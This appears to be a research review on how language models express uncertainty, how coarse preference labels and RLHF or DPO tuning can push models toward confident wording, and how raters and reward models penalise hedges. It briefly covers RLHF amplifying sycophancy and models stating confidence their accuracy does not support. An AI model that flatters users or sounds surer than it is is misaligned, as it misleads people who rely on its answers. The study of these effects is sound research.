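Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models are consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the starting number on average. Four of the smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, the error they would have had by always answering 50.

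A model that uses few phrases to express doubt has to cover many numbers with each, so some of the error is unavoidable even if the model has a much finer sense of its own accuracy. If a model ends up with only k different numbers, at best each one sits in the middle of a band 100/k points wide. A random point in a band is on average a quarter of the band's width from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k points. GPT-5.4 ended up with nine different numbers, which gives a minimum of 2.8 points, and its actual error was 5.0.

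### How models use them

A model can interpret "very likely" as people do and still misapply it in its own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions and include expressions of uncertainty, then found the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were correct. For answers with a single phrase, this number is roughly the share that were correct. The table compares GPT-4o's results on science questions with average human readings of the phrases, which the researchers compiled from earlier studies.

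| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "sure" | 83% | 84% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

In these answers, "I think" was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The individual values are uncertain, though, because the researchers fitted them to 300 questions. The value of zero for "likely" suggests that the word appeared in few answers, most of them wrong. The values also describe one older model on one kind of question.

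In the same work, the researchers also used people's readings to turn GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3.1's phrases into confidence scores. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41 (chance is 0.5). So the phrases usually carried some information about whether an answer was right, but readers who took them at face value would often have misjudged how much.

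*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) similarly defines the confidence of a phrase as the observed accuracy of the answers that contain it, and concludes that the phrases are an unreliable guide to whether a model is right. Together with the reading tests, this suggests that models' main fault is in matching words to answers, since newer models' understanding of probability words is fairly close to that of humans.

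### What readers do with a model's wording

Many model answers contain no verbal probability. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people react to plain answers and hedged ones. They asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them the start of a reply from an imaginary AI system called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". The participants never saw the city, so they could judge only the wording. For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

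Participants relied on confident phrases nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements, such as "The answer is", about as often. When Marvin hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model can therefore sound certain without using words like "certain". If training removes "I think" from "I think it was 1903", many readers will treat the result much like "I'm certain it was 1903". In the same work, Zhou and colleagues found that raters tended to choose hedged answers less often, so training could well remove such hedges.

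Participants showed no such agreement about phrases that fell between confident and doubtful, which some relied on and others didn't. This is a problem for anyone who wants models to express finer degrees of confidence in words, because readers' reactions were least predictable in the middle of the scale.

Zhou and colleagues then gave new groups of 25 people 50 questions each, with feedback after every decision. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. In one group, Marvin was always confident when right and hedged when wrong, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

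For a second group, five of the first 20 answers were confident and wrong. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time on those 20 questions. Marvin's wording matched its accuracy for the remaining 30, but participants still made the right decision only 86% of the time. They had also become slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. When Marvin instead hedged too much early on, participants made the right decision 66% of the time at first and 98% of the time afterward.

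These samples are small, all the participants were in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying. The exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. But the slow recovery fits older research on human speakers, summarised by Ulmer and colleagues. That research found that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while people who hedge keep more of their listeners' trust.

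Later work shows that readers respond to length as well as wording. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study, led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers, in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when they didn't make it more accurate. Explanations that reflected the model's uncertainty helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

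Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's readings of models' hedges on a much larger scale in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Crowd workers then rated 10,000 of these answers from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded, with five ratings for each answer.

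Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings passed the researchers' checks. Some workers had clearly ignored the instructions, for example by giving 100 to a noncommittal answer. But the checks also removed any rating more than one standard deviation from the average that reliable workers gave for that level. This excluded honest differences in interpretation as well as mistakes, so the remaining data make hedges look clearer than they are.

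Even against these tidied averages, GPT-5's estimates of how confident an answer sounded were typically off by about 13.5 points (the square root of a mean squared error of 183). A much smaller model trained on human ratings was off by about 7. General language ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will interpret hedges as people do, though that skill is fairly easy to teach.

### Two raters, one "probably"

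Raters who interpret words such as "probably" differently can give different preference labels even when they agree about everything else. Suppose two raters both think there is a 70% chance that the Tour de France began in 1903, and both want an answer to express exactly that much confidence. They could still disagree about whether "It was probably 1903" is better than "I'm 80% sure it was 1903" if they take "probably" to mean different probabilities.

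One rater reads "probably" as 55%, which makes the first answer 15 points too low. The second answer is 10 points too high, so this rater prefers it. The other rater reads "probably" as 75%, which makes the first answer only 5 points too high, and prefers that one. The raters have the same beliefs and apply the same standard, but they give opposite labels because they interpret the first answer as making different claims.

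The labels alone don't show whether the raters split for this reason, differed in taste, or guessed. With many such pairs, the reward model would learn that the two wordings are about equally good, even though each rater had a definite view. A finer scale for preference strength wouldn't fix this, because both raters could truthfully tick "slightly better" for opposite answers. Showing raters the intended meaning next to each phrase would probably help more.

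A language model that labels the pairs would avoid much of this disagreement, since it would interpret the words in roughly the same way throughout. But its interpretation might differ from the users'. If it takes "likely" to mean 80% and users take it to mean 65%, its labels will consistently favour "likely" for claims with an 80% chance of being true, and that wording will leave those users less sure than they should be.

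## Does a coarse label distort what the model learns?

Even if all raters agreed on what "probably" means, coarse labels could still cause the reward model to learn the wrong gap between two answers' scores. In theory, coarse labels need not change the gap, but under some conditions they exaggerate, erase or reverse it. Tuning then magnifies whatever gap the reward model has learned, even when the labels are fine-grained, and might turn a modest gap into a fixed habit of wording.

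### When coarse labels add only noise

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues give a condition under which coarse labels cause no lasting distortion in what the model learns. They treat each label as a number, with 1 for "A is better", 0 for "B is better" and 0.5 for a tie. A five-way form adds 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.25 for "B is slightly better". For every pair of answers, the average label must equal the true preference probability, which is the share of the whole population that would prefer A.

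Very different forms can meet this condition. The table shows one way each could do so when 70% of people prefer A. The variance measures how widely individual labels spread around their average.

| Form | Labels that average 0.7 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 70% "A is better", 30% "B is better" | 0.21 |
| Three-way | 40% "A is better", 60% tie | 0.06 |
| Five-way | 80% "A is slightly better", 20% tie | 0.01 |
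| Soft label | Always 0.7 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues prove that all such forms have the same expected loss. If z is the label and d is the reward gap (A's score minus B's), the loss for one pair is

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

Because z only multiplies the two logarithms, averaging the loss over many labels gives the same result as inserting the average label. The expected loss is therefore lowest at the same gap for every form in the table: d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, where σ(d) = 0.7. With unlimited data, a reward model would learn the same thing from two-way choices as from soft labels.

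With limited data, coarse labels are noisier. The variances in the table imply that it takes about 350 two-way labels to estimate the average as precisely as 100 three-way labels do. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer labels meeting the condition never make a reward model more prone to fitting random noise than two-way labels do, and usually make it less prone. But noise alone is no reason to expect overconfidence, because it is as likely to shrink a gap as to widen it, and more data reduces it.

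### How the condition fails

Liu and colleagues call their condition "wisdom of the crowd", after a 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The average was accurate because some people guessed too high and others too low. If everyone had rounded up to the next 500 pounds, the average would have been far too high, no matter how many people guessed.

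Raters who share a rounding habit create the same problem. Suppose every rater thinks there is a 70% chance that A is the better answer. The reward gap d that the model learns depends on how they report that belief. If their choices vary in that proportion, 70% of the labels are for A and the model learns a gap of 0.85. If they all pick the likelier winner, every label is 1 and the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d rises, so the gap grows without limit. If the form allows ties and they all consider 70% too close to call, every label is 0.5 and the gap is zero.

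Real raters differ in their beliefs, which makes these results less extreme. Suppose their confidence that A is better is spread evenly from 40% to 100%, averaging 70%.

| How raters answer | Labels | Average label | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the belief as a number | 0.4 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pick the likelier winner | 5 in 6 for A, 1 in 6 for B | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Tick "tie" between 30% and 70% | Half for A, half ties | 0.75 | 1.10 |
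| Tick "tie" between 20% and 80% | 1 in 3 for A, 2 in 3 ties | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Two-way choices nearly double the gap in this example. A tie option brings it closer to the right value, but it can still be too high or too low, depending on how large a difference raters will still call a tie.

Whether 1.61 is wrong depends on what the reward model is for. If it is meant to predict how many people would choose A, 1.61 is correct, because five in six would. A two-way label from a randomly chosen rater meets the condition almost by definition. The label is biased only as a record of how sure raters were, but that is what the overconfidence hypothesis is about.

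In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers rely on the condition without realising it, and ask how far real raters meet it. In their model, a rater judges some pairs carefully and chooses at random on the rest. If raters chose at random on 20% of pairs, a true preference of 70% would show up as 66%, and the gap would fall from 0.85 to 0.66. Carelessness therefore has the opposite effect to always picking the likelier winner, which widens gaps.

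Real labels probably reflect both habits. In the small repeat test described earlier, people often reversed choices they had called only "slightly better". Raters with a fixed rule and stable beliefs would have repeated nearly all their choices, so an unlimited gap is an extreme case.

Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This gives the category a definite number, but raters would have to estimate other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

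### Large gaps from single labels

Gaps can also grow too large even when raters disagree in the right proportion, because most datasets contain only one label for each pair, and on a two-way form that label is always 0 or 1. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry model then fits the data best with an infinite gap. In practice, the gap stays smaller because a reward model tends to score similar pairs similarly. If raters chose the plain answer in seven of ten nearly identical pairs, no single gap can fit all ten labels.

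When this restraint is weak, a reward model can learn which answer is better but greatly overestimate by how much, as a simulation by Liu and colleagues shows. They trained two reward models on 32,768 pairs without ties and compared the models' predictions with the intended probabilities, which came from a larger reward model. Both models picked the right answer in more than 92% of held-out pairs, but their losses were 1.04 and 6.48, worse than the 0.69 that would result from predicting 50% for every pair. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

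More categories don't automatically solve the problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each degree of preference as a range of reward gaps and learns the boundaries between the ranges from the data. The paper proves that once a reward model puts every training pair in the correct range, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number greater than 1 always lowers the loss. There is again no finite best answer, so the paper adds a penalty for large boundaries.

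In their tests, the wrong answer never outscored the right one by more than 2.5 points with that penalty, but did so by as much as 20 points with a standard Bradley–Terry model. A 20-point gap amounts to predicting that only about one rater in 500 million would prefer the right answer. The penalty may account for part of the difference, since it also limits the scale of the scores.

### What averaging, smoothing and early stopping repair

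One way developers can keep gaps from growing too large is to have several people rate each pair and use the share who chose A as a soft label. This reduces random variation but can't correct a habit that all the raters share. If five raters are each 70% sure that A is better and each picks the response they think is better, the average label is still 1. Even if each has an independent 70% chance of choosing A, all five will do so about 17% of the time.

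Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a lower number, such as 0.9, and a label of 0 with 0.1. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes the equivalent for DPO, the method that trains the language model directly on the labels. With smoothing, DPO adjusts the model until its implied preference matches the label, rather than continuing to push that preference towards 100%.

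Smoothing limits the exaggeration but doesn't restore the lost information. If all the raters pick the more likely winner, pairs they were 70% and 99% sure about both end up with a gap of 2.2. If their choices already split in proportion to their confidence, smoothing makes the gap too small (0.66 instead of 0.85 in the 70% example). It has no effect on ties, whose label stays at 0.5.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers in 2017, but that doesn't limit the gap either. When every label favours A, the loss still falls as the gap grows.

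Early stopping means ending training before the reward model fits its data too closely. It works reasonably well because even a gap with no upper limit grows slowly. In an idealised case where a single gap starts at zero and every label favours A, the gap would reach about 2.2 after 10 units of training, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. But the final gap depends on how long training lasted, not on how sure the raters were.

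### How tuning multiplies the odds

Once the reward model has learned a gap, tuning converts it into a change in wording. For a single prompt, tuning looks for the probabilities π(y) of the possible answers y that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the drift penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore be the same for every answer:

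r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β = constant.

Rearranging gives the rule that DPO relies on, log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + another constant. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to statistical physics and control theory.

Subtracting the equation for a hedged answer from the one for its plain counterpart removes the constant and leaves

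odds of plain over hedged after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(gap/β).

If the gap comes from a Bradley–Terry model in which a share p of raters prefer the plain answer, the multiplier is (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). The table shows the effect on a model that initially writes plain answers 30% of the time, assuming the same gap between every plain answer and its hedged counterpart.

| Raters who prefer plain answers | β | Odds multiplied by | Plain answers after tuning |
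|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 58 | 96% |
| 60% | 0.05 | 3,300 | 99.9% |
| 53% | 1 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 53% | 0.1 | 3.3 | 59% |
| 53% | 0.05 | 11 | 83% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 53/47 preference would multiply the odds by about 165,000. But only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

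The penalty has so little effect because switching style adds little divergence. Suppose a model starts out writing plain and hedged answers equally often. If it switches entirely to plain answers, the divergence is ln 2, which gives a penalty of 0.07 at β = 0.1. With a 60/40 preference for plain answers, the switch raises the average reward by 0.20.

These multipliers also change how much coarse labels matter. For the earlier raters, whose beliefs ranged from 40% to 100%, soft labels at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of A's style by about 4,800, and two-way choices would multiply them by almost 10 million. Either way, the model would write in that style practically all the time, so nearly doubling the gap would make almost no visible difference.

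Coarse labels make the most difference when raters are nearly undecided. If every rater is 53% sure that the plain answer is better, training on soft labels multiplies the odds of the plain answer by 3.3, and training on ties leaves them unchanged. But if every rater picks the answer they think is probably better, the gap and the odds grow without limit. Smoothing those labels to 0.9 would help very little, because the resulting gap of 2.2 would still multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion.

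### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a tuned model virtually disregards what a minority of raters prefer. If 51% of raters prefer one answer and developers maximise reward with no penalty, the best model gives that answer every time. Xiao and colleagues prove that collapse can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so replacing every coarse label with an ideal soft label would not prevent it.

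Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Xiao et al. and Slocum et al. attribute it to the drift penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that the objective as a whole produces collapse, whichever algorithm optimises it. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since the odds depend on the gap divided by β, and a larger gap has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

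Xiao and colleagues identify a separate effect of the starting model. The tuned model reproduces the raters' odds only if β is 1 and the starting model assigns both answers equal probability. For pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the starting model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, perhaps because longer answers have much lower probabilities. The reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. A tuned model can therefore underuse a style because the starting model rarely used it, rather than because tuning amplified a majority preference.

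Their experiments also suggest that real training can end up far from the theoretical optimum. They designed a different penalty that should, in theory, make the tuned model match the reward model's preferences, at least among answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. On a measure where zero is a perfect match, standard RLHF scored 2.23 with Llama-2-7B, and the new penalty reduced this to 1.57.

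Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that common algorithms approximate the optimum only when a sufficiently flexible model is trained nearly to completion. Stopping earlier generally has a milder effect. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the logarithm of the odds between two outcomes changes linearly during training under idealised conditions. A run that stops halfway on that scale would multiply the odds by the square root of the full amount, or 7.6 instead of 58. But early stopping can't remove the bias, as Xiao and colleagues point out, because training still has the same target.

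A model that can't represent the ideal spread of answers may also collapse further than the formula implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that, with a weak penalty, training such a model will tend to concentrate it on a small number of highly rewarded outputs. This prediction is qualitative.

Slocum and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that collapse affects confidence. They split the drift penalty into two separately weighted parts, one for variety and one for staying close to the starting model. On two multiple-choice tests, standard DPO made token probabilities less well calibrated than before preference tuning. With the same preference labels, a higher weight on variety made them better calibrated than before tuning. The way developers optimise can therefore make token probabilities overconfident, even when the labels don't change. The experiment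 did not measure stated confidence.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results somewhere between standard training and matching the raters' proportions exactly. They suggest that some disagreement in their data was random error, which favouring the majority helps to filter out. If 60% of raters prefer "1903" to "1905" because 1903 is correct, a model that always says "1903" is better than one that says it 60% of the time.

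Collapse could also produce the flattening that one form of the hypothesis predicts. Suppose "I think", "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm certain" start out equally common and score 0, 0.2 and 0.4. At β = 0.1, their shares after tuning would be about 2%, 12% and 87%. If "I'm certain" scores highest whatever the question, the model will express almost only one level of confidence, even if every label was a precise probability. It can keep several levels only if the best-scoring phrase changes with how likely the answer is to be right.

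### DPO and limits on the odds

DPO is more likely to produce gaps that keep growing because it has no separate reward model, whose training normally limits them to some extent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes this point to Azar and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that a model trained with DPO may give the same answer every time. If the labels for a pair are unanimous, the best-fitting odds are infinite for any β.

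Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which sets a finite target instead. For a label of 1, the target is a rise of 1/(2β) in the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 148 at β = 0.1. A version for soft labels scales the target by 2p − 1, so a label of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 7.4, compared with 4,800 under the standard objective.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair, but doesn't stop both probabilities from drifting away from the starting model.

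### Why a larger gap need not mean more confidence

None of this shows that coarse labels make a model sound surer. A larger gap between answers raises stated confidence only if confident wording is itself correlated with winning. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result that makes this precise. For any measurable feature of an answer, such as the confidence it expresses,

change in the average = Cov(feature, e^(r/β)) / average of e^(r/β),

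where Cov is the covariance, and both it and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. If confidence has no covariance with the exponential of the reward, average confidence stays the same, however large the gaps are.

Suppose a model gives the right year for the first Tour de France half the time, and hedges half the time whether it is right or wrong. The right year scores 2 points more than a wrong one, hedging doesn't affect the score, and β is 1. Tuning raises the share of right answers from 50% to 88%, and the share of unhedged answers stays at 50%. If coarse labels widened the gap to 10 points, almost every answer would be right, and half would still be unhedged.

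Now suppose the starting model already hedges sensibly, giving plain answers 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. The reward still depends only on the year. Tuning raises the share of plain answers from 50% to 73%, because plain answers are more often right. But accuracy rises even more, from 50% to 88%, so a rise in confidence after tuning does not by itself show overconfidence.

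Overconfidence appears when raters can't check the year and 60% of them prefer the plain version. At β = 0.1, tuning raises the share of plain answers from 50% to 98% without changing accuracy. This can happen even if raters don't dislike hedging itself, as long as hedged answers tend to have some other feature that raters disfavor, such as being longer or more awkward. If raters preferred hedged answers, the same process would make the model hedge too much.

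If 99% of the starting model's answers are plain, tuning can raise that share by at most one percentage point. Average scores can also be misleading when β is small, because the exponential in the formula gives much more weight to the highest-scoring answers. Hedged answers could score better on average and still become rarer if a few plain answers score exceptionally well.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting the user predicted whether tuning made models more or less sycophantic. This supports the formula's account of the direction of change for agreement, but not for hedging.

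Coarse labels can affect whether a model learns to hedge more or less, as well as by how much, if weak preferences point one way and strong preferences the other. Suppose that on 80% of pairs, mostly trivia, raters are 53% sure that the plain answer is better. On the other 20%, mostly medical questions, they are 90% sure that the hedged answer is better. On average, they are 44% sure that the plain answer is better, so soft labels would slightly favour hedging. But if raters always pick the answer they think is more likely to be better, the plain answer wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that learns a single overall score for hedging would then penalise it even where raters strongly preferred it, though a model that can tell trivia from medicine could still learn to prefer hedges on the medical questions.

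## Do raters and reward models penalise hedged answers?

The main alternative to the coarseness explanation is that raters may prefer confident answers. Finer labels would record this bias but not remove it. If a rater leans 70% towards "1903" over "I think it was 1903" because the first reads better, a finer label records 0.7 instead of an outright win. That label still favours the plain answer, and tuning on even a slight preference can teach the model to answer that way consistently.

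### When a rater should prefer the confident version

Raters are sometimes right to prefer confident wording. Suppose one version of an answer states 90% confidence and another states 60%. If the answer is right, the two versions have Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.16 (lower is better), so a rater who knows it is right should prefer the confident one. If the answer is wrong, the scores are 0.81 and 0.36, and a rater who knows that should prefer the cautious one. A rater who can't tell should choose the confident version only if the answer seems at least 75% likely to be right.

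Evidence of a bias against hedging therefore has to come mainly from wrong answers and answers that raters can't check. The answers being compared also need to have the same content, because a hedged answer may lose for being vaguer, longer or less accurate.

### Hedges in four preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges in four datasets that the OpenAssistant project had used to train an open reward model, including OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Each comparison has one chosen text and one rejected text, so texts with hedges won about 47% of their comparisons.

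Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" did little better. They appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so texts containing them won about 48% of the time. Raters therefore showed no preference for emphatic certainty, and any bias they had was a mild one against hedging.

In a second count, which compared the kinds of text directly, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Even if these figures are read in the way that gives the larger gap, plain texts won only about 54.5 of every 100 comparisons with hedged texts.

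These numbers don't fit a single scale of preference. If plain wording beats emphatic wording by 9 points and emphatic beats hedged by 8, then under the Bradley–Terry model plain should beat hedged by about 17 points, but the observed margin is 9. The three comparisons use different pairs, which probably differ in much more than their wording. One of the datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not record human choices.

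Hedged texts may also have lost because they were worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chatbots to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty, 53% of the answers with emphatic phrases were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. If each pair matched a random emphatic answer with a random hedged one, a rater who ignored wording, picked the correct answer whenever only one was correct, and otherwise tossed a coin would choose the emphatic answer about 60% of the time.

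That tilt is larger than the one in the datasets. The datasets' texts come from other models and tasks, so the calculation can't show that accuracy explains their tilt. But it does show that raters could produce a tilt of this size without disliking hedges.

### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) deliberately varied the wording of answers from five models. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions, with hidden instructions to be either authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic". One group of crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness.

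The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table compares the share of answers in which each group marked a factual error.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also missed more inconsistencies with the prompt in those answers. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

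This is stronger evidence of bias than the dataset counts are, because it concerns errors that raters should have penalised. If assertive wording keeps a rater from noticing an error, the rater will score the answer too highly even with no preference for confidence itself.

The evidence that raters prefer assertive answers is less clear. Quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), and the cautious answers received the lowest scores. But as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, assertive answers may be better, or good answers may strike people as assertive. Raters also found it hard to judge one aspect of an answer at a time. They marked answers to a different prompt as less factual, although the facts were no worse.

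The cautious instruction also changed what the answers said. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model claimed not to know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater who marks that answer down is penalising an unhelpful answer, whatever they think of hedging. The instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of the main analysis and report that including them doesn't change the conclusions much.

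Working conditions probably make raters rely more on wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may judge by superficial features, and that raters who must answer when unsure may record something that isn't a preference. It recommends adding options such as "unsure" or "cannot judge".

The two explanations therefore overlap. When a form offers only two choices, a rater who can't decide on the facts has to decide on something else, which could be the wording. An "unsure" option would remove some of these forced choices from the data, but only when raters realise they are unsure, and Hosking's crowd workers noticed the fewest errors in the answers that needed the most checking.

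### Reward models go further than raters

The reward model trained on the four datasets penalised hedges much more heavily than the labels did. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by one of 30 common openings. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings predicts that about 997 raters in 1,000 would choose the plain one. In the datasets, plain texts won at most about 545 comparisons in 1,000, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.18 points. If these scores carried over to real answers, the reward model would have greatly exaggerated a slight preference for plain answers.

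The reward model's scores may not carry over to complete answers, because the test answers stopped after the opening. The model scored "I think it's" with no city after it, and its training data probably contained few answers like that. The scores also don't match how people responded to the same phrases. People relied on plain and emphatic openings about equally often, but the reward model scored the emphatic ones 3.2 points lower.

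Leng and colleagues tested complete answers from RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. They added a line asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then made two copies of each answer, one ending with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The copies were otherwise identical, so length, tone and accuracy could not explain a preference between them.

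The reward models favoured high confidence scores for rejected answers as well as chosen ones. When the researchers attached low scores to the chosen answers and high scores to the rejected ones, the models preferred many more of the rejected answers than before. The same happened with a model trained by DPO.

But a rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong. In one test item, someone asks how to detail a car, and the rejected answer sensibly describes washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing. A confidence of 2 out of 10 would be too low for that answer, so a reward model that prefers the copy with the high score isn't making a mistake. The experiment shows that reward models favour high scores, but it overstates how often they are wrong to do so.

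Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally contains neither requests for confidence scores nor answers that include them. If so, raters can't have directly taught the reward models that "Confidence: 9" is better than "Confidence: 2". The models may have generalised from raters' reactions to other confident wording, or they may have picked up the association before preference training, when they learned to predict ordinary text. A finer rating scale would do little to correct an association learned from ordinary text.

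### Newer reward models and complete answers

The problem persists in recent reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and one that led a standard ranking of reward models. They used four sets of questions with known answers and phrased each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

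They also described how an unbiased reward model that is competent at the task should rank the four possible answers. A plain correct answer should come first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. Under this standard, a rater who knows the answer can prefer it without a hedge. A preference counts as a bias only if it puts a wrong answer above a right one, or a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one.

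The reward models fell well short of this standard. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it dropped by an average of 22.6 percentage points. They usually scored a plain wrong answer higher than a hedged version of the same answer. On school mathematics, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher in fewer than 6% of cases.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge (points) | Lost after correction |
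|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |

The first row is the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested on bare openings. With complete answers, it lost the least accuracy of the five. When it ranked the answers correctly without hedges, it preferred the plain version of the correct answer to the hedged one in only 64% to 79% of cases, depending on the question set. This suggests the test with bare openings exaggerated how much it penalises hedges. However, the loss was small partly because the model was weak. In a separate test on school mathematics, it picked the right answer only about half the time even without hedges, so it had little accuracy to lose.

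The newer models almost always preferred plain answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time on questions it could answer and 98.6% of the time on questions it got wrong, so its own uncertainty made almost no difference.

The one clear exception was the Allen AI model on a set of questions with especially plausible wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore favour hedges where they are warranted, though this one didn't do so on the other three sets.

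Fein and colleagues tested only one hedge, "I'm not entirely sure", which is quite strong. A milder phrase such as "probably" might draw a smaller penalty. All the questions had checkable answers, so the results may not apply to advice or essays.

### Removing the penalty

The correction in the last column of the table works inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over a sample of hedged answers, did the same for plain versions of the same answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that tracks hedging. They then removed that direction from every new answer before the model scored it:

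h_corrected = h − (p·h) p.

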